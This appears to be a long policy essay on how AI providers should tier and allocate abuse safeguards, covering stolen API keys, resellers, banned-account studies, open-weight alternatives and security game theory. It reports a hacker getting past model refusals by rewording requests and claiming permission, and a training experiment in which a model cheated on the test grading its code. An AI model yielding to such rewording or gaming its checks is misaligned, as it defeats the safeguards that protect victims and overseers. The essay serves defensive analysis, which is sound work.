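Some users had no reason to move. A customer of a different reseller used Opus 5, a much stronger model, to draft a complete grant application on pox viruses in about an hour. The classifier didn't block it, partly because the stated aim was to weaken a virus.

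### Resellers and stolen keys

Resellers buy or steal access to commercial models and sell it on, often to people the provider would turn away. The access they sell includes API keys that customers accidentally left in published software. A thief can also use a stolen key instead of selling it. In spring 2026, a French-speaking activist attacked European political parties and media for a month using only stolen keys. Criminals linked to the extortion group ShinyHunters used one victim's key for about three weeks to attack other organisations.

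A stolen key defeats tiering because the thief's requests arrive mixed with the customer's own, and the provider attributes them all to an established customer with a real company, a valid card and a good record. In the airport model, the attacker has stolen the pass of someone who cleared the background check, rather than fooling or avoiding the check.

The security company Symantec measured interest in hijacked access by setting up a decoy that looked like an unprotected AI service. The decoy received more than 127,000 outside requests from tens of thousands of addresses, according to *Hackers hijack exposed AI models to launch cyberattacks at victims’ expense* (Markovic, 2026). Most came from people looking for models, trying stolen keys or searching for exposed files, so the total is not a good estimate of the number of attacks. But in one case, the people running an automated attack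 sent the decoy their complete instructions for it.

Markovic lists three advantages of hijacking a model: the victim pays, the attacker stays anonymous, and no provider can ban the attacker's account. Only the last two relate to safeguards. A thief who wants free computing would steal keys even if providers didn't check anyone, and a decoy can't distinguish that thief from one whose account a provider has just closed.

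Resold access is also unreliable for buyers. One Russian- and Ukrainian-speaking group advertised cheap Claude access but passed customers' requests to a different model and stole their login details. Such fraud may discourage some adversaries, as a safeguard would.

Restricting access to vetted organisations has worked better so far. Anthropic observed no attempts to copy Mythos 5, which only approved organisations can use. Another group attacked about thirty AI companies in four days, partly to reach a Claude model before its release, but it failed to reach the model. A restricted model's protection also depends on the security of the companies around it, though, and the same group had already stolen working keys from one of them.

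### A study of 832 banned accounts

In *Mapping AI-enabled cyber threats*, Guru, Moix and Klein (2026) analysed 832 accounts that Anthropic had banned for malicious cyber activity between March 2025 and March 2026. They summarised what each account did and matched it to MITRE ATT&CK, a standard catalogue of attackers' techniques, producing 13,873 observations. They also gave each account a risk score from 0 to 100, based on the attacker, how much the model contributed, and the actual or possible damage.

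The share of accounts with at least medium risk rose from 33.5% in the first half of the year to 56.1% in the second. Guru and colleagues accept that better detection may have contributed. The share would also have risen to about 56% if 60% of the low-risk attackers had left and nobody else had changed. The researchers do have other evidence that attackers' behaviour changed, since a growing number asked for help operating inside networks they had already entered.

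About 80% of the accounts misused Claude Code, Anthropic's tool for programmers. The study doesn't include how many honest users choose the same tool, so we can't tell from this figure whether attackers sought it out as a weak tier. Attackers who used only the chat interface, only the API or only coding tools had statistically indistinguishable risk scores, which gives a provider little reason to guard one of these routes much less than the others.

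The number of techniques an account used was only weakly correlated with its risk score (r = 0.27). The highest-scoring attacker, a group that ran a largely automated espionage campaign, used 30 techniques, no more than some low-risk accounts. A provider that first investigated the accounts using the most techniques could easily have left this group until later.

The study shows heavy use of commercial models but can't test for displacement. It doesn't include accounts from both before and after a particular safeguard was introduced, or any from other companies. Guru and colleagues also chose accounts with enough detail to classify, which probably excludes much of the abuse spread thinly over many accounts.

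### What bans can't measure

All of these reports have a selection problem, because a provider can describe only the abuse it finds. A fall in bans may mean less abuse or attackers who are better at hiding. Even a real fall in abuse on the provider's service is ambiguous, since the provider's records don't show whether attackers gave up or downloaded another model.

Anthropic found no malicious cyber activity on Fable or Mythos in the cases it reported in September, apart from Zhipu's attempted copying, and credits its safeguards for this. But the report covers December 2025 to August 2026, and Fable 5 came out only in June and was unavailable for part of that summer, so attackers had little time to use it or be caught.

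Outside evidence can reveal abuse that a provider missed. Anthropic identified a Russian propaganda operation in the Central African Republic only after independent investigators sent it a tip. In another case, the security firm OALABS obtained the working files of a man who had hacked at least 14 companies with help from Opus 4.5 and GPT-5.2. Uren (2026) reports in *Open-Weight Model Advances Make the Mythos Debate Moot* that across more than 1,000 sessions, GPT-5.2 flagged one violation and Opus 4.5 flagged nine. Each time, the hacker reworded the request, stressed that he had permission and got what he wanted. The providers may have noticed more than they told him, but he evidently kept working.

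### Why offenders still use commercial models

Adversaries still use the big commercial models, so they don't always choose the least protected tool. Anthropic's September report lists a Russian espionage operation, ShinyHunters and a network of fake dating apps among Claude's users. The dating apps' operator used Claude to send about 2.36 million messages in two weeks while posing as real people. Google Threat Intelligence Group found groups working for North Korea, Iran, China and Russia using Gemini.

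A provider's report can't show what share of offenders use commercial models, because the provider can't see offenders who use other models. But offenders go to the trouble of stealing keys or paying resellers for access, which suggests that they find commercial models better than those they could download for free.

The Xanthorox case supports this. Its sellers advertised it on criminal forums as a private, self-hosted AI built for hacking, which should have been easy to deliver with an open-weight model. But Google's investigators found that it ran on several commercial products, including Gemini. They concluded that criminals struggle to develop their own models.

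Abusers may choose commercial models partly for their quality. The man who hacked 14 companies often gave Claude only vague instructions and let it work out the rest, so he might have got stuck with a weaker model. Commercial models are also convenient, because they need no special hardware and come with good tools. Enforcement is often too weak to outweigh these advantages. The dating apps' instructions to Claude, for example, read like those of an ordinary role-playing service, and Claude almost always stayed in character in the exchanges Anthropic sampled.

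### What Britain's cyber agency saw

On 24 November 2026, the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), which sees attacks from the victims' side, reported in *Familiar weaknesses, exploited faster* a marked rise since September in attacks using "agentic offensive frameworks". These programs let an AI model carry out an attack step by step, and security professionals originally designed them to test defences. According to Martin (2026), in *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks*, the agency said attackers' costs had fallen largely because such frameworks were widely available, "combined with cheap, capable open models or illegal API resellers".

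This is evidence that attackers use routes with weak checks, but not that stronger checks elsewhere sent them there. The agency's explanation concerns price, speed and the spread of the frameworks, and Martin doesn't say how many attacks there were or compare these attackers with those who use ordinary accounts. Safeguards on the leading models did become stricter in 2026, so they could have contributed, but so could the arrival of better free software.

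The two routes that the NCSC joins with "or" also differ in what a provider can do about them. A reseller of commercial access still sends its customers' requests to a provider, which can detect them, block them and ban the account. A provider can't do this when attackers run an open-weight model on their own computers. The right response depends on how many attackers use each route, which the NCSC doesn't say.

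Both groups are using the tools for familiar purposes. The agency found that attackers were not exploiting new weaknesses, and that basic security practice would have prevented nearly everything it had seen.

### How far the outside option limits a provider

An adversary can pursue the same goal with an open-weight model, which the provider doesn't control. The less the adversary loses by switching, the less the provider can achieve with stricter checks.

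Let *U* be what the best commercial model is worth to an adversary, *k* the cost of getting past its safeguards, and *O* what the adversary could gain with the outside option. The adversary stays with the commercial model as long as

*U* − *k* > *O*

Suppose *U* is $10,000 and *O* is $7,000. If getting past the safeguards costs the adversary more than $3,000, he leaves and gains $7,000 elsewhere. Raising that cost to $30,000 doesn't reduce his gain any further, so the provider can reduce it by at most *U* − *O*, or $3,000.

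The formula also explains why adversaries might use commercial models heavily even when good open-weight ones are available. With a stolen key, the victim pays for the computing, so *k* can be close to zero or even negative, and a commercial model needs to be only slightly better to be worth using.

How much an adversary loses by switching to an open-weight model depends on the task. AISI estimated that open-weight models lag by four to seven months in cybersecurity. An evaluation that Uren cites found the open-weight Kimi 2.5 competitive with Opus 4.5 and GPT-5.2 on structured cybersecurity tasks, though worse at finding and exploiting vulnerabilities. Kimi 2.5 came out about two months after Opus 4.5. Uren thinks the man who hacked 14 companies could now do the same with Qwen 3.6, which runs on a local computer. Nobody seems to have tested that, but if Uren is right, adversaries already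 lose little by switching for routine hacking.

Uren concludes that trying to keep dangerous models away from criminals is "an unwinnable battle" and that governments should concentrate on better security for potential victims. The argument is strong for routine attacks, and it fits the NCSC's finding that basic precautions would stop most of them. It is weaker for tasks that only the newest closed models can do. For those tasks, *O* may stay close to zero until AISI's "adaptation buffer" runs out, so strict safeguards can prevent nearly all of the gain until then.

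Developers who copy leading models have especially poor alternatives when they are blocked. A developer trying to catch up with Claude's latest model can't learn its newest abilities from an older open-weight model. The main alternative is another leading company's model, as Zhipu found, so safeguards against copying would achieve much more if leading companies strengthened them together.

Copying can also improve everyone else's outside option, *O*. According to Anthropic, Alibaba used Claude's reasoning to help train Qwen 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7, and Claude's safeguards don't carry over to a model trained this way. How much of Qwen's ability came from Claude is unknown. If much of it did, thousands of lightly checked accounts helped produce the model that Uren expects hackers to use next, and better checks on those accounts would have kept *O* lower for longer.

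## How to set the tiers

Few operators can use their strongest safeguard everywhere, so they have to decide how weak each tier may be. Security game theory models this decision as a Stackelberg game, in which the defender moves first by dividing its safeguards among the possible targets. The adversary then observes the division and attacks wherever it expects to gain most.

*Defending against Terrorist Attacks with Limited Resources* (Powell, 2007) used this approach to work out how a government should divide its spending among sites that terrorists might attack. In August 2007, police at Los Angeles International Airport began using a program based on such a game to decide where to put road checkpoints and send dog patrols. *Software Assistants for Randomized Patrol Planning for the LAX Airport Police* (Jain, Tsai and colleagues, 2010) reports that officers at those checkpoints had inspected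 285,589 vehicles by January 2009. The count shows that the police could run such a schedule, but not whether it prevented any attacks.

In *Incentive-Aware AI Safety via Strategic Resource Allocation*, Kim, Choo and colleagues (2026) propose using the same games to protect AI systems. For example, a company could use one to divide its reviewers among coding, medicine and law, assuming that attackers will look for the area with the least monitoring. The researchers haven't yet tested this on a real system.

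### The equal-gain rule

To minimize the adversary's expected gain, the defender first strengthens the tier that offers the highest gain until it offers no more than the second highest. The defender then strengthens both together, adding each further tier when its expected gain ties for the highest, until the budget runs out. Every strengthened tier then offers the adversary the same expected gain.

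Suppose that a success in the salient tier is worth 10 to the adversary and a success in the bulk is worth 4. The catch rate is the chance that a safeguard stops an attempt, and the operator can afford catch rates that add up to 1. The adversary's expected gain is the value of a success multiplied by the chance of getting through:

| Catch rate, salient tier | Catch rate, bulk | Expected gain, salient tier | Expected gain, bulk |
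|---|---|---|---|
| 0.900 | 0.100 | 1.00 | 3.60 |
| 0.500 | 0.500 | 5.00 | 2.00 |
| 0.714 | 0.286 | 2.86 | 2.86 |

If an operator puts 0.9 on the salient tier, the adversary attacks the bulk tier and gains 3.6. Splitting protection so that the adversary gains the same amount from either tier reduces that gain by about a fifth. Protecting both tiers equally would be worse than either of these splits, because the adversary could then gain 5 from the salient tier.

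If there is a third tier in which a success is worth 1, the operator should leave it unprotected, since the adversary can already get 2.86 elsewhere. *Designing the Game to Play* (2018) credits Kiekintveld and colleagues with the general result that a defender can get its best outcome while protecting only the targets that tie for the adversary's highest expected gain. Dividing protection in proportion to value, 10 to 4 to 1, would waste some protection on the third tier and let the adversary gain 3.33 from the salient tier. Jain and colleagues object to such weighting because it ignores how attackers will respond.

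The values in this calculation have to include everything the adversary can gain in a tier, such as the income from all of Michael Smith's plays rather than just one.

Penalties also affect how much checking a tier needs. Das, Yu and Zhang (2026), in *Optimally Auditing Adversarial Agents*, consider an agency that audits some claims for benefits and penalises false ones. If a false claim pays *g*, the penalty is *F* and the agency is willing to leave cheats an expected gain of *u*, it should audit a share

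*p* = (*g* − *u*) / *F*

of those claims. Suppose *u* is $100 and the penalty is $2,000. The agency then audits 45% of claims that pay $1,000 and 20% of claims that pay $500. It audits none that pay less than $100. With a penalty of $10,000, the audit rates fall to 9% and 4%.

Das and colleagues assume that the penalty at least cancels the gain from cheating. Online operators often can't impose a penalty that large because cheaters can easily replace a closed account, so they have to rely on high catch rates instead.

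### When the bulk costs more to check

The bulk usually contains far more items than the salient tier, so raising the bulk's catch rate by one point tends to cost more. Suppose it costs three times as much. On the same budget, the operator's best choice is a catch rate of 0.647 in the salient tier and 0.118 in the bulk, which limits the adversary's gain to 3.53. If the operator raised the salient tier's catch rate to 0.9, it could afford only 0.033 in the bulk, and the adversary would gain 3.87.

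Very unequal tiers can therefore be right, and rebalancing them may help little. In this example, moving to the best split reduces the adversary's gain by only 9%. The operator would need a 57% larger budget to bring the gain down to 2.86, as in the earlier example. The operator could also look for a cheaper way to check the bulk. If that check cost one and a half times as much as the salient one, the adversary's best gain would fall to 3.16.

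A real operator has to estimate all these values, which Kim and colleagues consider one of the main difficulties. They point out that an AI system has no fixed list of targets, and that its risks change as models and attackers adapt. An adversary may also combine several tasks that each look harmless.

Attackers may care about risk as well as average gain. Under the equal-gain split, an attempt on the salient tier has a 29% chance of winning 10, while one on the bulk has a 71% chance of winning 4. A cautious adversary would prefer the bulk. Qian, Haskell and Tambe, in *Robust Strategy against Unknown Risk-averse Attackers in Security Games*, note that studies have found such caution among terrorist groups. An operator facing cautious adversaries should protect the bulk somewhat more than the equal-gain split does.

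### Attacker value and harm

The equal-gain rule minimises the adversary's gain, but the operator should usually care more about the harm to victims. *Choosing What to Protect* (Bier, Oliveros and Samuelson, 2007) therefore gives each target one value for the attacker and another for the defender.

The next table compares two invented cases, with the same attacker values of 10 and 4 and, once again, equal costs in the two tiers. In case A, a successful attack does 100 units of harm in the salient tier and 5 in the bulk tier. In case B, these amounts are reversed.

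| Catch rates, salient and bulk | Adversary chooses | Expected harm, case A | Expected harm, case B |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.90 and 0.10 | Bulk | 4.5 | 90 |
| 0.72 and 0.28 | Bulk | 3.6 | 72 |
| 0.70 and 0.30 | Salient tier | 30 | 1.5 |

In case A, the operator wants the adversary to attack the bulk tier, so concentrating safeguards on the salient tier does little damage. In case B, the same policy sends the adversary to the tier where a successful attack does the most harm.

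The best catch rates in the table depend on tiny differences in the adversary's expected gains. An operator that slightly misjudges those gains could send the adversary to the wrong tier, so it should leave a margin. In case B, catch rates of 0.5 in both tiers would allow 2.5 units of harm instead of 1.5, but the adversary would keep choosing the salient tier unless a success in the bulk was worth more than 10, two and a half times the operator's estimate.

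Pushing abuse into a less harmful tier can therefore be a success. Bier's 2005 report on the same model, also titled *Choosing What to Protect*, argues that occasional small or moderate attacks may be a sign that a defence is working. Similarly, Das and colleagues' best audit policies make one type of false claim slightly more attractive than the others, so that people who still cheat choose the type the agency can best tolerate.

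The same reasoning implies that a target can be too secure. If strengthening it mainly diverts attackers to a more damaging target, the defender would do better to leave it weaker, even if the extra protection were free.

Shifting abuse elsewhere counts as a success only if total harm falls. When Meta's system shifted scam advertisements from Taiwan to other countries, the new victims could lose just as much. The operator also has to measure harm to the people affected rather than to its own reputation, or it will be tiering by salience again.

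### Random deep checks

Targeted checks tend to miss abuse that nobody suspects. An operator can supplement them by picking a small share of all items at random and examining those thoroughly. If it samples 1% of items and the examination detects 90% of abuse, the chance of catching at least one of *n* abusive items is

1 − (1 − 0.01 × 0.90)ⁿ

| Abusive items from one source | Chance of catching at least one |
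|---|---|
| 1 | 0.9% |
| 50 | 36% |
| 500 | 98.9% |

Random checks therefore work well against abuse that depends on volume, because one detection can lead the operator to everything else from the same source. They are almost useless against a single grave act, such as one request for a dangerous laboratory protocol, which they would miss 99.1% of the time. To catch that request, the operator needs a check on every conversation, such as the first stage of a cascade.

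The 98.9% figure also helps only if the operator can trace the items to a common source. Suppose the adversary spreads the 500 items over 500 accounts that the operator can't connect. The operator will find four or five items on average, close those accounts and leave the other 495 or so running.

In a comment on Bruce Schneier's blog post *Randomness at Airport Security* (2007), a reader described the same problem at an airport. The reader said a family had taken raw meat through Mexican customs, where a light showed at random which travellers would be searched. The light selected each person separately, so if one member of the family was selected, another carried the bag.

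The number of samples an operator needs depends on how common the problem is. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) proposes auditing whether research staff still understand work done with AI. If a quarter of that work would fail an audit, 17 random audits have a 99% chance of finding at least one failure. If only 1% would fail, 17 audits have a 16% chance, and the laboratory would need 459 to reach 99%.

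Random checks may also fail to discourage cheating, even when they find a lot of it. *Audit Where Hacks Pay* (2026) describes an experiment in which a model learned to solve programming problems but could cheat on the test that graded its answers. A more reliable checker audited a third of the answers that passed.

Cheating disappeared within about ten training steps in all three runs when audits targeted groups of answers where cheating was rewarded. With random audits, the model cheated on 36% to 52% of its answers at the end of training, compared with 53% without audits. Yet in the first few steps, about 45% of the random audits caught cheating, compared with 55% to 63% of the targeted ones. A model in training differs from a human adversary, but both tend to repeat behavior that is rewarded.

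An operator should aim most of its deep checks at the tiers where adversaries stand to gain most and reserve some for a purely random sample. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* also recommends keeping some audits random so that the organisation can track trends.

### Raising the floor

The floor is the minimum level of safeguards in every tier, so an adversary can't avoid it by changing tiers. This is why Martonosi and Barnett found it so valuable in airport screening. Powell similarly distinguishes guarding one site from spending on border defence or intelligence, which can protect every site at once.

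In the example with equal costs, suppose the operator adds a basic check that stops 30% of all attempts, independently of its other safeguards. The adversary's expected gain falls from 2.86 to 2.00 in both tiers. The operator would need a 30% larger budget to get the same result by strengthening the tiers separately.

Whether a higher floor is worthwhile depends on its cost, and universal checks can be expensive, as Meta's estimate for verifying all its advertisers suggests. In this example, a higher floor would not be worthwhile if it cost more than that 30% increase in the budget.

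### Hiding the tiers

In a model by Bier and colleagues, the defender prefers to make its protection public, because an attacker who can see that the most valuable targets are well protected may give up or choose a target where an attack would do less damage. An operator might expect hiding its tiers to work better, since hidden car trackers protected even the cars that didn't have them.

But their model assumes that the defender can divide protection as finely as it likes. Bier gives air marshals as an exception. A government can't put part of a marshal on every flight, so it puts marshals on some flights and keeps secret which ones.

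Secrecy also helps an operator that has divided its protection badly. Suppose the operator sets a catch rate of 0.9 for the salient tier and 0.1 for the bulk. An adversary who doesn't know this may attack the salient tier because it is worth more, and gain 1 on average. Once he learns the catch rates, he switches to the bulk and gains 3.6 on average. With the equal-gain split, he gains 2.86 on average in either tier, so learning the catch rates doesn't help him.

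Kim and colleagues recommend assuming that attackers can see the defender's policy, even though real attackers usually know only part of it. A policy that works under that assumption should still work if some of it leaks.

Extra protection can reveal a weakness. *Allocating Defensive Resources with Private Information about Vulnerability* (Powell, 2007) analyses a defender that knows which sites are vulnerable when the attacker doesn't. Spending more on a very vulnerable site reduces the damage an attack there would do, but may also alert the attacker to the weakness. An AI company that suddenly adds a classifier for one subject may face the same problem.

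Secrecy also makes it harder for honest users to follow the rules or appeal a decision, and for regulators to judge whether the tiers are sensible. A reasonable compromise is to publish the rules and the rate of random checks but keep secret which items the operator will check. The Los Angeles schedule relies on the same distinction, since its designers assume that an attacker knows how often the police guard each place but not where they will be on a given day.

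### Moving users between tiers

An operator can also move a user to a stricter tier when it sees signs of abuse. Suppose 1% of accounts are abusive, and a warning sign is 20 times as common among them as among honest accounts. An account that shows the sign has about a 17% chance of being abusive. Closing all such accounts would mostly punish honest users, so extra checks are a better response. If an account shows a second, independent sign of the same strength, the chance rises to about 80%.

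Moving users to a lighter tier is riskier because adversaries can deliberately qualify for it. If an account faces fewer checks after six quiet months, an adversary can open hundreds of accounts and wait. They can also steal an account that already qualifies. Operators should therefore give more weight to evidence that is hard to fake, and keep checking trusted accounts at random.

Frequent changes to the tiers themselves may be less useful. Das and colleagues found that, under certain assumptions, an agency that chooses the right audit rates in advance gains nothing by adjusting them after seeing the overall pattern of claims. But their agency knows how much each false claim pays and how common each type of applicant is. An AI company knows much less about its adversaries, so it has more reason to learn from experience.

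### Sharing signals between providers

An adversary who spreads an attack over several products may leave only a faint trace in each. Bono (2026), in *The Adversarial Discount*, models a defender that has to protect *N* products or other points of attack with a fixed capacity to process warning signs. He calculates how much an extra unit of attacking effort achieves compared with an extra unit of defensive effort. Before either side invests in AI, that ratio is

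*R* = *b* × *N* / (1 + *γ*(*N* − 1))

Here *b* is the ratio with only one point of attack, and *γ* measures how well the defender connects warning signs, from 0 (not at all) to 1 (completely). A ratio above 1 favours the attacker.

If *b* is 0.5 and the defender has ten products, the ratio is 5 if the products are not connected. It falls to 0.91 when *γ* is 0.5, and to 0.5 when *γ* is 1. At that point, adding products no longer helps the attacker. This result depends on Bono's assumption that each new product takes an equal share of a fixed capacity. If the defender's capacity grew as it added products, connecting them would matter less.

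Bono extends the argument to separate companies, though he doesn't derive this extension from the formal model. A company that shares a warning bears the burden of sharing it but receives only part of the benefit, so companies will tend to share too little. They may also spend too much on private defences that mainly divert attackers to others. Bier likewise found that separate defenders can waste resources competing to look less inviting than one another.

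It is doubtful that AI companies overspend in this way. In both models, the defender bears the loss from a successful attack. But when someone misuses an AI model, most of the harm usually falls on people outside the company, so the company may well spend too little.

When companies share warnings about abuse, one that wrongly identifies a customer as a criminal can lock that person out of several services at once. Competing companies may also be reluctant to reveal how they detect abuse. They can reduce these problems by sharing descriptions of abusers' techniques and details of confirmed fraudulent payment methods rather than customers' conversations, and by requiring each company to investigate before it acts on a warning.

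### Testing the weakest tier first

Companies want to test their strongest safeguards, because a failure there would be embarrassing or very dangerous. But an adversary who can choose will look for the easiest route they find acceptable, and a company can't apply the equal-gain rule without knowing how hard that route is.

Majumdar and Chavan show how much neglect can matter. Suppose a system has *N* weaknesses, and each round of testing has at least a chance *ε* of finding any particular one that remains. If the company repairs everything it finds and no repair later fails, it has found them all with probability at least 1 − *δ* after

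ln(*N* / *δ*) / *ε*

rounds. With 100 weaknesses and a 5% chance of finding each one per round, 185 rounds are enough for 99% confidence. If the company tests a weak tier so rarely that the chance is only 0.5%, the number rises to 1,843.

Testing goes faster if each repair also blocks similar attacks. But a product that gains new abilities also gains new weaknesses, so there may always be some the company hasn't found. It also has to repeat old tests, because a later update can undo a repair.

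Repair speed also matters. In Majumdar and Chavan's model, the attacker gives up when the defender's rate of finding weaknesses, multiplied by its rate of repairing successful attacks, reaches a threshold. A company that doubles its discovery rate can therefore deter the same attacker while repairing half as fast. But if finding weaknesses is expensive and successful attacks do little damage, the cheapest policy allows some attacks to continue.

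Testing order should depend on severity as well as weakness. A tier that an expert can break in ten minutes deserves early testing if adversaries can do serious harm there or use it to get what a stronger tier is meant to block. Testing can come later if breaking the tier produces only minor harms, such as rude poems.

### What operators should measure

To find out whether adversaries are moving, an operator needs to start collecting data before it strengthens a tier. The most useful measurements are:

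| Measurement | What it helps the operator learn |
|---|---|
| Abuse in a random sample from every tier | Whether abuse rose in one tier as it fell in another |
| What blocked users and linked accounts do next | Whether they stop, try again or change tiers |
| What adversaries chose and where the system sent it | Whether they moved or the operator's software rerouted them |
| Time and money that testers need to succeed in each tier | Which tier has become the easiest target |
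| Street prices of accounts, stolen keys and working jailbreaks | Whether access has become harder for real adversaries |
| Harm per successful attempt in each tier | Whether a move made matters better or worse |
| Abuse first reported by outsiders | How much the operator's own systems miss |
| Honest users blocked, delayed or driven away in each tier | What the safeguard costs |

The operator should first introduce a safeguard for a randomly chosen group of users, when this is safe, so that it can compare them with users who don't have the safeguard yet. The groups should be large and separate, such as whole regions, so that adversaries can't easily switch between them.

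Rare abuse is difficult to measure. Suppose 0.10% of items in the bulk are abusive, and displacement would raise that to 0.12%. To have an 80% chance of detecting the change at the usual standard of statistical significance, reviewers would have to check about 430,000 items before the change and another 430,000 after it. They could detect a doubling to 0.20% with about 23,500 items each time. A small operator may therefore detect only large changes through random sampling, and will have to rely more on what blocked users do next.

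To detect moves from one company to another, competitors could agree to publish abuse rates for the same months, measured in the same way.

### Costs to privacy and honest users

Many of these measures require the operator to look more closely at people who have done nothing wrong. If an AI service handles a million conversations a day and examines a random 1%, it examines 10,000. If one conversation in 1,000 is abusive, about 9,990 of those examined are innocent, and some will concern illness, debts or family trouble. The operator can have software do most of the reviewing, hide users' identities from human reviewers and delete the samples quickly, but strangers will still read some private conversations.

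Linking accounts creates different risks. Members of a family may share a payment card, and thousands of students may use one university network. An operator that treats a shared card or network as proof of a common owner could punish everyone who uses it for one person's abuse. The data it keeps to link accounts could also help a thief or a hostile government identify people who wanted to remain anonymous.

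Identity checks exclude some honest people. Refugees may lack the right documents, and a person hiding from a violent partner may have good reason not to give a name and address. An operator could let these users keep basic access by requiring proof of identity only for high-volume use or dangerous abilities.

These burdens belong in the calculation of where to put the next safeguard. Suppose raising the catch rate in the bulk costs three times as much in staff and computing and also drives away honest customers. The full cost is then higher than the staff and computing costs alone, and the best catch rate for the bulk is lower than those costs alone would suggest.
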